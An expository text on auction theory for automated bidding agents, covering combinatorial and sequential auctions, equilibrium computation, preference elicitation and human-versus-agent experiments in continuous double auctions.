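There are no formulas for larger auctions, so researchers compute equilibria as they do for first-price sales. However, a computed equilibrium can easily look more accurate than it is if the program limits which bids are allowed. For example, if bidders can bid only zero, the program immediately finds an "equilibrium" because nobody has another allowed bid to switch to.

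*Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that searches for an equilibrium and then checks the result in a separate step. The search starts from truthful bidding and repeatedly moves each bidder's strategy toward a best response to the others' strategies. The check then puts an upper bound on how much any bidder could gain by changing its bids, including at values the search never tried.

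The check divides the possible values into small ranges and uses a single bid within each. For a fixed bid, average profit rises in a straight line with the bidder's value, because the chance of winning and the average payment do not change. The best possible profit at each value is the highest of many such lines, so its graph can only bend upward. Within a range, a bidder can therefore never gain more by changing its bid than the larger of the gains at the two ends. For example, if the best responses earn 8 at a value of 40 and 11 at 50, and the strategy's bid earns 7.9 and 10.8, a bidder with a value in between can gain at most 0.2.

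The researchers tested the program on 16 versions of the local-global model with known solutions. Its bids were off by at most 0.0039, where local bidders' values ranged from 0 to 1, and a typical run took under two minutes. The tests also revealed a mistake in one published formula, which the economists who had derived it then corrected.

They then solved an auction with eight goods arranged in a circle. Each of four local bidders wanted one of two overlapping pairs of neighboring goods, and each of two global bidders wanted one of two halves of the circle. Local values went up to 1 and global values up to 2, and no bidder could gain more than 0.0019 by changing its bids. Solving the auction took about 3,900 hours of processor time with nearest-Vickrey payments and about 200 with first-price payments.

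Under first-price rules, local bidders often bid almost nothing for a pair they valued little, hoping that others would bid enough for the combination to win. A global bidder that valued one half much more than the other bid far below its value on the less valuable half, so that this bid would not beat its bid on the more valuable half.

Under the nearest-Vickrey rule, bids were close to true values, except that global bidders sometimes bid more than their value for the poor half. Even if such a bid loses, it can raise the VCG payments of the local bidders who win goods in that half. The rule then assigns those bidders more of the total payment, so the global bidder pays less for the half it wins. Overbidding carries a small risk of winning the poor half at a loss.

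The guarantee holds only when bidders' values are independent, and for correlated values the program only estimates the error. The program also let bidders bid only on packages they wanted, so it could not find the kind of bid that raised the local bidder's profit from 35 to 45.

### The combinatorial clock auction

Governments have often sold spectrum through the combinatorial clock auction, which adds package bids to the clock format. It raised more than $20 billion between 2012 and 2014, according to *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025). The first phase is an ordinary clock auction, and in the second, bidders submit sealed bids on as many packages as they like. The auctioneer then chooses the best combination from the bids in both phases, and winners typically pay nearest-Vickrey prices.

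An activity rule links the phases. A common version requires sealed bids to be consistent with the bidder's earlier choices. If a bidder asked for two blocks at a price of 10 each when it could have asked for three, it implied that the third block is worth no more than 10 to it. Its sealed bid for three blocks therefore can't exceed its bid for two by more than 10.

As a side effect, the rule can prevent a bidder from winning all the blocks. In an auction of four identical blocks with no minimum price, Ann asks for two blocks throughout the clock phase. Ben starts with four, drops to three when the price per block reaches 8, and drops to two when it reaches 10, which ends the clock phase. Ben can now bid at most 8 + 10 = 18 more for four blocks than for two. Ann has already offered 20 for her two, so Ben cannot win all four.

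But Ann's payment is the difference between Ben's bid for four blocks and his bid for two. If Ben bids only for two, Ann pays nothing. If he also bids as much as he can for four, she pays 18. His own payment depends on Ann's bids, so it is the same in both cases. He can raise his limit for four blocks further by asking for more blocks than he wants for longer in the clock phase, but he then risks winning them.

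Ben earns the same profit with either bid, but he may prefer that a competitor pay more. Levin and Skrzypacz, and separately Janssen and Karamychev, found equilibria in which bidders raise their rivals' payments in this way. An agent that maximizes only its owner's profit has no basis for choosing these bids, so its designer must decide what it should do. The designer should also budget for the possibility that rivals will push the agent's payment up to the limit.

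### Simulating the auction with learning agents

A bidder in a clock auction has to choose a package in every round, which makes equilibrium hard to compute. *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown, 2024) simulates clock auctions with agents that learn by repeated play, using two learning algorithms.

One study used learning agents to examine what happens when several bidders try to reduce their demand at once. Suppose five blocks are for sale and two bidders are each bidding for three, but both want to drop to two. Accepting both requests would leave a block unsold, so the auctioneer needs a rule for which reductions to process. Changing that rule gave the agents a reason to bid differently, and revenue and auction length changed substantially.

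When the researchers simulated straightforward bidders instead, they reached the opposite conclusion about the rule's effect. Testing an agent only against straightforward rivals, as much earlier work did, may therefore be misleading. Simulated learners are also imperfect rivals, since they may settle on behavior that is not an equilibrium. The researchers released their simulator, which designers can use to test agents under different rules.

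### Learning values from queries

Because nobody can report a million package values, researchers have studied how to learn the important ones from a few questions. A value query asks what a particular package is worth. A demand query gives a price for each good and asks which package the bidder would buy, so every clock round is a demand query. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) explains that a modest number of demand queries can replace a value query, but for many natural kinds of valuation, a modest number of value queries cannot replace a demand query.

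Earlier systems fitted a statistical model to bidders' answers and used it to choose the next question. More recent ones use neural networks, and some use demand queries instead of value queries. Asking fewer questions would save a lot of effort, since Canada's 2014 spectrum auction took 108 rounds over 22 business days. *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero, 2026) describes an earlier method that estimates bidders' values and picks the prices most likely to match supply and demand. In one benchmark, it needed 4.5 rounds on average, while ordinary price adjustment needed 21.3, even when the researchers chose the best step size for each auction afterward.

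Paul Tosta and colleagues point out that the most promising price is not always the most informative one. Suppose two bidders compete for one item, and their values are 2 and 1 with probability 25 percent, 4 and 3 with probability 35 percent, or 6 and 5 with probability 40 percent. Exactly one bidder will want to buy the item only if the price lies between the two values.

The earlier method starts at a price of 5, which works 40 percent of the time. If it fails, the method can't tell which of the two remaining cases applies, because nobody wants the item at 5 in either one. It then has to try 3 and perhaps 1, for an average of 1.85 rounds. Starting at 3.5 works 35 percent of the time, but if it fails, the two remaining cases have different numbers of buyers, so the next price always works. The average is 1.65 rounds. With more possible cases, the gap between the averages grows without limit.

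The researchers trained a neural network over complete auctions, and in all five training runs it learned to open with an informative price. In tests with many goods, the network chose prices using 300 to 900 times less computing time than the earlier method. But among auctions that every method completed, the earlier method needed fewer questions in three of four test settings. The experiments assumed that each bidder wanted a single package, that the auctioneer already knew which one, and that bidders answered truthfully.

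That last assumption matters to someone building a bidding agent, because an auctioneer that learns from the agent's answers gives it a reason to distort them. Rivals may also learn from the answers. *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026) warns that answers in financial markets can reveal a trader's inventory or plans.

An agent can also query its own owner, who rarely has a complete list of package values. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) combines language models with established learning methods so that a program can learn a bidder's values through conversation and then take part in the auction on the bidder's behalf. The owner has no reason to mislead the program but may not know the answers to its questions.

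## Goods sold one after another

Auctioneers often sell identical cases of wine one at a time, in immediate succession. A bidder who loses one case can try for the next, so losing matters less than it would in a single sale. Nobody has found an equilibrium for a market as complicated as the travel game, but there is an exact solution when identical goods are sold in sequence and each bidder wants only one, though real prices often differ from those it predicts.

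### Bidding when there will be another sale

Suppose two cases are sold one after another in second-price auctions, and four bidders want one case each. The bidders' private values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. The second sale is the last, so a bidder with a value of 60 bids 60 in it, as in any single second-price auction.

In the first sale, the bidder should bid less than its value of 60. A small change in its bid only matters if its strongest rival is bidding almost the same amount, and if everyone uses the same strategy, that rival's value is also about 60. If the bidder loses, the rival takes its case and leaves. The other two bidders have values below 60, so the bidder is sure to win the second case at the higher of their two values, which averages 40. It expects a profit of 20 from the second sale, so it should pay no more than 40 for the first case.

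With *n* bidders, *k* goods and evenly spread values, the equilibrium bid in sale number *j* is

*b(v)* = *v* × (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − *j*)

Trifunović (2014), in *Sequential Auctions and Price Anomalies*, gives a second-price example with five bidders and three goods. Each bidder offers half its value in the first sale, two-thirds in the second and all of it in the third. Under first-price rules, the bid in each sale is the same as the second-price bid one sale earlier, so the bidder with a value of 60 in the four-bidder example would bid 30 and then 40.

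Shading brings a modest gain. If the other three bidders play equilibrium, a bidder with a value of 60 earns 15.1 on average by bidding 40 and then 60, compared with 13.1 by bidding 60 both times.

### Why prices should stay level

Each bidder raises its bid from one sale to the next because fewer goods are left per bidder. But the bidder with the highest value wins first and leaves, which reduces competition. In equilibrium these two effects cancel. With four bidders, the second-highest value averages 60, and the first price is two-thirds of that value, or 40 on average. The second price is the third-highest value, which also averages 40.

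Whatever the first price turns out to be, the next one is expected to equal it. Milgrom and Weber showed that this holds for any distribution of values, as long as bidders are risk-neutral, want one good each and have independent private values. They wrote the paper, *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding, II*, in 1982 and published it in 1999. Weber also published the result in 1983. If the first case sells for 50, the bidder who set that price has a value of 75, and the higher of the two values below 75 averages 50, so the second case is also expected to sell for 50. If prices were expected to fall, bidders would do better to sit out the early sales.

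When bidders' values depend on one another's information, prices should rise from one sale to the next. Each winning bid reveals the winner's signal, which gives the remaining bidders less reason to fear the winner's curse.

Even the standard model can have equilibria with falling expected prices as well as ones with level prices. Lebrun (2024), in *Price expectations in IPV sequential second-price auctions*, found the exact condition on the distribution of values under which both kinds exist, whatever the number of bidders. Roughly, values have to become rare very quickly above some point.

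### Prices that fall

In *How auctions work for wine and art*, Ashenfelter describes seeing "the repeal of the law of one price" at the first wine auction he attended. He then collected prices for identical lots sold in succession between August 1985 and December 1987.

| Auction house | Observations | Price rose | Price fell | No change | Average ratio of second price to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
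| Christie's, London | 2,370 | 11% | 27% | 63% | 0.994 |
| Sotheby's, London | 1,646 | 9% | 26% | 65% | 0.988 |
| Christie's, Chicago | 499 | 18% | 37% | 45% | 0.988 |
| Butterfield's, San Francisco | 100 | 20% | 41% | 39% | 0.966 |

Prices usually stayed the same, but when they changed, they were at least twice as likely to fall as to rise. The average drop was small but far too consistent to be due to chance. Other researchers have found falling prices for cattle, stamps, flowers, Picasso prints and apartments. In the apartment auctions, prices fell by 10 percent between the first sale and the last, and differences in quality explained at most a quarter of that.

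Prices do not always fall from one sale to the next. They have risen in sales of library books and Israeli cable television licenses, and *Revisiting the declining price anomaly in wine auctions* (McManus, Sharma and Alleruzzo, 2016) found no decline at the Chicago Wine Company.

One explanation for falling prices is that wine auctioneers often let the first winner buy the remaining lots at the same price. Black (1992), in *Price differences between successive auctions are no anomaly*, shows that competition for this option can push up the first price. Graddy and Ashenfelter (2019), in *Art Auctions*, object that the option has value only if the winner uses it, and then all the lots sell at one price. Prices have also fallen in sales without the option.

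Another explanation is that risk-averse bidders will pay a little more now to avoid an uncertain price later. McAfee and Vincent, in *The Declining Price Anomaly*, found that under the usual model of risk aversion this holds only if bidders do not become more willing to take a given gamble as they get richer, but most economists think people do. Mezzetti (2010), in *Sequential Auctions with Informational Externalities and Aversion to Price Risk*, avoids this problem by assuming that each extra dollar of price hurts more than the last, as it would for a buyer who has to borrow.

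Suppose each of the four bidders in the example minds a price in proportion to its square, and their limits, the most they would pay, are still evenly spread between 0 and 100. A bidder with a limit of 60 expects a later price that averages 40, but the average of its square is 1,800. A guaranteed price of 42.4 would bother the bidder just as much, so the bidder offers 42.4 in the first sale, and prices fall by about 6 percent on average. Mezzetti could reproduce Ashenfelter's much smaller drops with ten moderately cautious bidders, but only by assuming that low limits were far more common than high ones.

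The explanation for falling prices that matters most for software is that some bidders use the wrong rule. In November 1981, Sotheby's sold seven identical leases on a communications satellite, one after another. The first sold for $14.4 million, and each of the next five sold for less than the one before, down to $10.7 million. The seventh sold for $11.2 million. Milgrom and Weber suggest that many companies had told their agents to buy one lease if they could get it for less than some maximum. To be sure of following that instruction, an agent has to bid up to the maximum in every sale until it wins one.

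If four bidders who each want one good have values of 80, 60, 40 and 20, and they bid their full values in two successive second-price auctions, the first good sells for 60 and the second for 40. The bidder with a value of 80 wins the first auction and earns 20, but it would have earned 40 by skipping that auction and winning the second for 40. In equilibrium, both goods sell for 40.

The government canceled the satellite sale because the identical leases had sold at different prices. The owner then offered them to anyone for $13 million, and several companies that had bid more than that declined.

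A program that bids up to a fixed limit in every sale makes the same mistake as these companies. A rival that expects this can easily exploit it by waiting. But if everyone waits, the early sales become cheaper than the later ones. In a wine auction, an agent gains only about 1 percent by waiting, and it could get nothing if the first winner takes all the lots.

### A stream of auctions as a dynamic program

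An agent does not need an equilibrium to put a value on waiting. Suppose it wants one camera worth *v* to it, and there will be a series of second-price auctions for identical cameras. Let *W(t)* be the profit it expects when *t* auctions remain. If it wins now at price *p*, it earns *v* − *p*. If it loses, it can expect *W*(*t* − 1). Winning is better when *p* is less than *v* − *W*(*t* − 1), so it should bid

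*b* = *v* − *W*(*t* − 1)

This is the ordinary rule for a second-price auction, applied to the camera's value minus the expected profit from carrying on. The expected profit then satisfies

*W(t)* = *W*(*t* − 1) + average of max(*v* − *W*(*t* − 1) − *p*, 0)

with *W(0)* = 0. The agent can start from the last auction and work backward, a method called dynamic programming.

Suppose the camera is worth $100 and the highest rival bid in each auction is equally likely to be anywhere from $50 to $150. In the last auction the agent bids $100. It wins half the time, at an average price of $75, so *W(1)* is half of $25, or $12.50. With two auctions left it therefore bids $100 − $12.50 = $87.50, and bids for earlier auctions are calculated the same way.

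| Auctions left | Best bid | Expected profit | Expected profit from always bidding $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| 2 | $87.50 | $19.53 | $18.75 |
| 3 | $80.47 | $24.17 | $21.88 |
| 5 | $72.49 | $30.04 | $24.22 |
| 10 | $63.89 | $37.07 | $24.98 |

An agent that always bids its full value loses little profit when there are two auctions, but a third of its profit when there are ten. If the auctions go on forever and each wait costs the agent $2, it should bid $70 every time, because at that bid the average gain from one more auction is also $2.

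The same idea works under first-price rules. The agent uses Friedman's formula with *v* − *W*(*t* − 1) in place of *v*.

This method treats the price in each auction as independent of earlier prices. That is reasonable on a large site where different people bid each day, but not in a room where the losers stay for the next lot. Suppose an agent with a value of 60 takes part in many sales like the four-bidder example and finds that it earns about 11 on average after losing the first case. It would then shade its bid by 11, to 49, when it should shade by 20, to 40. The average is too low because it includes sales the agent lost to a much stronger bidder, and in those sales the remaining rivals are more likely to be strong too. The agent should instead estimate its future profit from sales that it only just lost. In this example, the mistake reduces the agent's profit by about 1 percent.

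### Complements in sequence

When goods are complements, an agent's position depends on what it already owns as well as on how many sales remain. In *Sequential Auctions for the Allocation of Resources with Complementarities*, Boutilier, Goldszmidt and Sabata modeled agents that bid for the resources they need one at a time. The agents use dynamic programming, with a state that has to include the goods they hold.

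Let *V(S)* be the expected profit from the remaining sales onward if the agent holds the set *S*, not counting what it has already paid. After the last sale, *V(S)* is simply the value of *S*. Before that, a good on sale is worth

*V*(*S* with the good) − *V*(*S* without it)

to the agent. Each sale then becomes a single auction for an item with that value, and the agent can use an ordinary method such as Friedman's to choose its bid.

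Suppose an agent values goods A and B at 30 together and at nothing separately. The seller auctions A and then B under first-price rules, and the highest rival bid for each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. If the agent already holds A, its best bid for B is 15, which wins three-quarters of the time and earns 11.25 on average. If it does not hold A, B is worthless to it. Winning A is therefore worth 11.25, and the best bid for it is about 5.6, which wins 28 percent of the time.

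The agent still faces the exposure problem, because it will fail to get B a quarter of the times it buys A, but the figure of 11.25 already allows for that risk. The agent also avoids the pair bidder's mistake of treating committed money as money it could still save.

The calculation grows quickly because each extra good doubles the number of sets the agent might hold. An agent with a limited budget must also track how much money it has left.

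The agent needs a forecast of rival bids in each sale. Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2011), in *Sequential Auctions and Externalities*, note that Boutilier and colleagues assumed a fixed distribution of these bids, and that good allocations emerged in experiments when all the agents used the method repeatedly. The agents in those experiments could therefore learn from experience, but each ignored the effect of its own bids on later prices.

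That effect can be large. Suppose four bidders each want two identical goods and value the second at 1.5 times the first. In Trifunović's account of the equilibrium under second-price rules, a bidder that values the first good at 60 and the second at 90 bids 90 in the first sale, because whoever wins the first good will bid more than anyone else for the second. If the bidder is tied with its strongest rival and wins, it will get the second good for 60, so it can pay up to 60 + 90 − 60 = 90 for the first without a loss. If it loses the first sale, it gets nothing.

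In this equilibrium, the bidder with the highest value wins both goods. The price falls because losers bid 1.5 times their value in the first sale but only their value in the second. This is another explanation for falling prices, and it doesn't require risk aversion or mistakes.

### When winning now raises the next price

Paes Leme and colleagues give an example in which an agent should let a rival win. Two goods are sold one after the other. Ann values each at 5 and both at 10, while Ben wants only one and values it at 4. Everyone knows these values.

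If Ann wins the first good, Ben will still be bidding for the second, and she will have to pay 4 for it. If Ben wins the first, he will drop out, and she will get the second for nothing.

| Winner of the first good | Ann's profit, before paying for the first good |
|---|---|
| Ann | 5 + (5 − 4) = 6 |
| Ben | 5 |

Winning the first good is therefore worth only 1 to Ann, although she values the good at 5. Ben knows he cannot win the second good if Ann takes the first, so he is willing to pay up to 4. He wins at a price of about 1, and Ann then gets the second good for almost nothing. This is the sequential version of demand reduction. The total value of the allocation is 9 instead of the possible 10.

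An agent that expected the second good to sell for 4 no matter who won the first would bid up to 5 for the first good, buy both for 4 each, and earn 2 instead of 5. To avoid this, its state has to include which rivals have already won. The first good may then have no single value to put into a bidding formula, because losing to a rival who will leave is better than losing to one who will keep bidding.

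Bids can also affect later sales by revealing information. If the seller announces the price in a second-price auction, the remaining bidders learn exactly what one of them bid. Milgrom and Weber left this case out of their model because it makes the bidders unequal. They also pointed out a problem with some of their results for sales without announcements. When bidders learn only that someone outbid them, those who bid higher learn more about how high the winner's bid was, so bidders may have a reason to bid more in the early sales. Milgrom and Weber could not complete the proofs and marked these results as doubtful. The problem does not arise with independent private values and single-unit demand, because a first-price bidder can then ignore past winning bids.

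### How much value a sequence can lose

Paes Leme and colleagues also worked out how bad the allocation can be when bidders know one another's values and play a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the strategies remain best responses to one another after any sequence of earlier results.

| Bidders | First-price sales in sequence | Second-price sales in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Each wants one good, and the goods may differ | At least half the greatest possible value | No guarantee |
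| Values of the goods simply add up | Fully efficient | No guarantee |
| Each extra good adds less value | No guarantee | No guarantee |

"No guarantee" means that the loss can be arbitrarily large in some examples. Such examples are worst cases, and Ann and Ben lose only 10 percent. But the same bidders would do better in simultaneous first-price auctions, where every equilibrium without random bidding is efficient.

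Second-price rules do worse because a losing bidder pays nothing, so a bidder can use its bids to threaten or inform rivals, who may respond by holding back in a later sale. A designer should therefore be careful with the rule of bidding one's value net of continuation profit. That rule is right when rivals' later behavior does not depend on the agent's bid, but second-price sequences give rivals the most freedom to base their later behavior on that bid.

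### Computing equilibria stage by stage

For most sequences of sales there is no formula for the bids, so researchers compute them with programs similar to the solvers for single auctions. In a sequence, a strategy must specify a bid for each value, in each sale, after each possible history.

In *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, Bichler's group trained bidders against one another using deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error. The networks found equilibria in models that nobody had solved before. In established models of sequential sales, they also found equilibria in which identical bidders use different strategies. A designer therefore cannot assume that an agent's rivals will play the textbook equilibrium, in which everyone uses the same strategy.

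The learned strategies are not guaranteed to be an equilibrium, so the group added a separate check that searches for a better strategy for each bidder. The check is approximate because it divides values and bids into steps and estimates profits from samples. They proved that its error shrinks with finer steps and more samples, provided that strategies do not jump as values change.

*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (2023) works backward from the last sale, instead of fixing the rivals' strategies for the whole sequence and looking for a best response. Its algorithm first finds an equilibrium in the last sale for each of a limited number of situations. The profits in those equilibria become the continuation values for the sale before, and the algorithm repeats this until it reaches the first sale. In the four-bidder example, it would first find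 that everyone bids their value in the second sale, and then solve the first sale as a single auction in which losing is worth the expected profit from the second.

The backward method breaks one long game into many single auctions, which are easier to solve and to check. It also gives a stronger guarantee than reinforcement learning, which limits how much a bidder could gain by switching strategies only on average over all its possible values. The backward method limits that gain for each value separately and after each history, which matters to an owner whose value is unusual.

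The method covers only independent values and strategies without random bidding, so it does not apply to oil leases or to sales where every equilibrium requires random bids. Nobody has proved that its search for an equilibrium in each single auction always converges, although the check shows whether the search has succeeded.

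## Continuous double auctions: software traders against people

Apart from the ticket trading in the travel game, the agents described so far have all been buyers. In a continuous double auction, such as a stock exchange, buyers and sellers can both make offers at any time. Nobody has found an equilibrium strategy for it that a program could use, so researchers wrote trading rules by hand and tested them against one another and, from 2001, against people.

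### How the market works

Buyers post bids and sellers post asks, and the exchange lists them all. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is the spread. If the highest bid is 95 and the lowest ask is 105, a new buyer can bid 96 and wait, or cross the spread by accepting the ask and paying 105.

The economist Vernon Smith ran small versions of this market with people and published the results in 1962. He gave each buyer a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum, and traders earned the difference between their limit and the price they traded at. When trading stopped, Smith handed out new money and goods for another round.

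One of Smith's designs had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with limits from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. The competitive equilibrium price is $2.00, at which six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell. Six trades among them produce the greatest possible total gain, $7.50. None of the traders knew the equilibrium price, yet prices moved toward it. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) reproduces Smith's data, in which the typical distance of prices from equilibrium fell from 11.8 percent in the first round to 3.5 percent in the fifth.

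### One buyer and one seller

Theory can solve a much simpler case. One buyer with value *v* and one seller with cost *c* each submit a single sealed offer. They trade if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, at the price halfway between. Chatterjee and Samuelson analyzed this bargain in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*. If *v* and *c* are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, one equilibrium is

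buyer offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12, seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4

The buyer's formula follows from the seller's. The seller's asks are evenly spread between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises its offer *b* slightly, it gains some extra deals, each worth *v* − *b*. It also pays half the increase in every deal it would have made anyway, which means whenever the ask is between 1/4 and *b*. The two effects balance when

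*v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2

and solving for *b* gives 2*v*/3 + 1/12. The seller's formula follows from the buyer's in the same way.

With these offers, the two trade only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 offers 0.48 and a seller with a cost of 0.45 asks 0.55, so they don't trade, although a trade would have gained them 0.15 in total. On average, the bargaining achieves 84 percent of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when the parties are unsure whether any gain from trade exists, no voluntary, unsubsidized bargaining rule can achieve all the possible gains.

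In one of the many other equilibria, the buyer offers 0.5 whenever its value is higher, and the seller asks 0.5 whenever its cost is lower. This achieves 75 percent of the possible gains, while the same arrangement at a price of 0.9 achieves only 27 percent. A program that used the first formula with a value of 0.6 would offer 0.48 and miss every deal with a seller who asks 0.5. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight laboratory experiments in which people captured much of the available gain and behaved roughly as in the first equilibrium.

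### Why the full market has no usable solution

In a continuous double auction, a trader also has to decide when to make an offer, how far to improve on the current best price and when to accept a standing offer. Each offer reveals something about the trader's limit, and everyone else can respond. As in a simultaneous ascending auction, a strategy would have to cover every possible course of the bidding.

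Supply and demand predict a price of $2.00 in Smith's market, but this is little help to a trader. The prediction depends on everyone's limits, which no single trader can see, and it describes the market only after it has settled. It doesn't explain how traders reach that price or what they should do before then.

### The Santa Fe tournament

In 1990 and 1991, the Santa Fe Institute held a double auction tournament for computer programs. Trading alternated between a step in which all traders could post offers at the same moment and a step in which the holders of the best bid and the best ask could accept each other's price, so faster programs had no advantage.

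Miller, Palmer and Rust, who organized the contest, reported that prices typically settled near the competitive equilibrium and that allocations were almost fully efficient. In *Characterizing effective trading strategies* (Rust, Miller and Palmer, 1994), they compared 30 of the programs and found that one that followed a simple rule of thumb did significantly better than those that forecast prices statistically, optimized explicitly or learned.

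The winner, entered by the economist Todd Kaplan, waited while others bargained. It stepped in when the spread was small, when the price compared well with the previous period's, or when time was running out. Suppose a rival buyer has raised its bid from 80 to 98 and a seller has come down from 120 to 100. Kaplan's program could then take the seller's offer at 100 without having revealed anything about its own limit or pushed the price up. Snipers on eBay wait for similar reasons.

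The strategy needs other traders to do the bargaining. If everyone waited, there would be no prices to react to until the last moments.

### Trading rules that fill the gap

Gode and Sunder (1993) asked how much intelligence Smith's results required. Their zero-intelligence traders chose prices at random, and the only constraint was that they could not trade at a loss. A buyer with a limit of 100 was equally likely to bid any amount up to 100. Markets of these traders were about as efficient as markets of people, although individual profits were further from equilibrium predictions.

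The economists concluded that the market's results come mostly from the rules of the auction. Dave Cliff, a computer scientist then at Hewlett-Packard, showed that their finding depended on the limits they had chosen. Suppose every buyer's limit is 100, every seller's is 50 and there are more sellers than buyers. The equilibrium price is 50, because sellers without a buyer would undercut any higher price. Random traders make deals anywhere between 50 and 100, and since they learn nothing, prices in later rounds are no closer to 50 than in the first.

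Cliff's own design, Zero Intelligence Plus (ZIP), adds a simple form of learning. A ZIP buyer works as follows:

1. Start with a profit margin and quote the limit times (1 − margin).
2. If a trade takes place below the current quote, raise the margin.
3. If a trade takes place above the current quote, or sellers refuse a higher bid, lower the margin.
4. Move only part of the way toward the observed price each time.

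A ZIP buyer with a limit of 100 and a margin of 20 percent quotes 80. If it sees a trade at 70 and moves its quote 30 percent of the way to that price, it quotes 77 next. If sellers then refuse a rival's bid of 85, it raises its quote to 79.4. Sellers follow the same steps in reverse. In Cliff's simulations, ZIP traders converged on the equilibrium price even in markets where random traders failed to.

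Gjerstad and Dickhaut independently designed a trader, now known as GD, that estimates the chance that a seller will accept each price. De Luca and Cliff (2011), in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, give the buyer's formula. Let *S* be the number of recent accepted bids and of asks at or below price *p*, and let *R* be the number of rejected bids at or above *p*. The estimated chance is

*f(p)* = *S*/(*S* + *R*)

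Suppose the recent record contains accepted bids of 60, 70 and 80, asks of 70 and 80, three rejected bids of 60 and one of 70. A bid of 70 would presumably have succeeded wherever a lower bid succeeded and failed wherever a higher bid failed. The table shows the calculation for a buyer with a limit of 100.

| Bid | *S* | *R* | Chance of a trade | Profit if it trades | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
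| 60 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 40 | 8.0 |
| 70 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 30 | 22.5 |
| 80 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 20 | 20.0 |

The buyer bids about 70. The exact bid depends on the smooth curve the program draws between these points. This is Friedman's method, with the probability taken from the market's recent record.

An IBM version called GDX also accounts for the value of waiting, much like the dynamic program for a series of camera auctions. If this buyer has three chances to trade and expects the record to stay the same, opening at 60 earns it 30.5 on average over the three chances, compared with 29.5 for opening at 70.

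Vytelingum's 2006 thesis introduced the adaptive-aggressive (AA) trader. It estimates the equilibrium price from recent trades and chooses how aggressively to bid relative to that estimate. Suppose a buyer has a limit of 130 and estimates the equilibrium at 100. A neutral buyer aims for 100, a passive one for less, and a fully aggressive one for 130, giving up profit for a better chance of a trade. The buyer becomes more aggressive when trades occur above its target and less aggressive when they occur below it. Slower learning adjusts to longer trends. The trader approaches its target in steps, for example bidding 90 when the best bid is 85 and its target is 100.

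### IBM's experiment

*Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) reported the first laboratory markets in which people traded with software agents. Six people and six agents took part, with three buyers and three sellers in each group. Some of the agents used ZIP and others a modified GD. In each of the six sessions, the experimenters changed the traders' limit prices three times, which moved the equilibrium price.

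The agents made significantly larger gains than the people in every session. The IBM researchers had not expected this, because markets of only people and markets of only agents had both come close to perfect efficiency. They were also surprised that prices in the mixed markets stayed far from equilibrium.

De Luca and Cliff repeated the experiment almost a decade later with nine sessions, three for each of three strategies. Traders received 13 units to buy or sell in each three-minute round, and the limits shifted every two rounds. In the table, 100 percent is what a group would have earned if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price.

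| Agents' strategy | Agents' profit | People's profit | Agents' average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 107.8% | 86.7% | 27% |
| GDX | 104.0% | 86.6% | 23% |
| ZIP | 101.4% | 94.1% | 9% |

Agents that earn more than 100 percent are profiting from other traders' mistakes. In some sessions, for instance, human sellers saw low prices at the start of a round and kept offering even lower ones. The agents were also faster. The most profitable units came first in each round, and the agents traded them with one another almost at once.

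The AA traders held back during this early phase, when prices were still settling, and traded later on better terms. De Luca and Cliff concluded that AA might be the best published strategy. Each strategy had only three sessions, with six newcomers to electronic trading in each, so the differences between strategies could partly reflect differences between the participants.

### When people won

In both experiments, traders started each round with a fresh set of orders. Real brokers receive orders throughout the day, so Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a review for the British government, tested a market in which orders arrived gradually. The AA agents no longer had a clear lead, and De Luca later reported that the people outperformed them.

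Researchers found two weaknesses in the software. The AA program accepted the best available price whenever the spread was less than 15 percent of the average of the best bid and ask, although Vytelingum had specified 1 percent. With a best bid of 93 and a best ask of 107, the spread is 14 percent, so an AA buyer would pay 107 when it could have bid 94 and waited. Each agent could also keep only one order in the market at a time, while people could have several.

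De Luca (2015), in *Why Robots Failed*, tested both explanations in 24 ten-minute sessions with economics students in Spain. The table shows how much more the agents earned than the people, as a percentage of the average of the two groups' profits.

| Agents' orders | Accept when the spread is below 15% | Accept when the spread is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | −18.4% | +3.4% |
| Several at once | −1.8% | +3.6% |

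The people's win in the first cell is statistically clear and the agents' win in the last cell is reasonably firm, but the other two differences could be due to chance. Each cell also seems to come from a single group of six students who traded six times in a row, so some of the differences may come from which students were in each group.

Even with both faults corrected, the agents had only a small advantage, although they typically completed a profitable order in under two seconds and the students took 10 to 20. Cartlidge and Cliff (2018) found in *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments* that faster agents could make markets less efficient. Agents that were faster than people also traded more among themselves, leaving people to trade with one another.

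### What the ranking depends on

AA kept its reputation until researchers varied the mix of traders. In a 2015 master's thesis, Vach found that a single ZIP trader among five AA traders earned 99.5 percent of its equilibrium profit, while the AA traders earned 88.5 percent of theirs. When AA, GDX and ZIP competed in 25 different proportions, GDX did best in 14, AA in 10 and ZIP in one.

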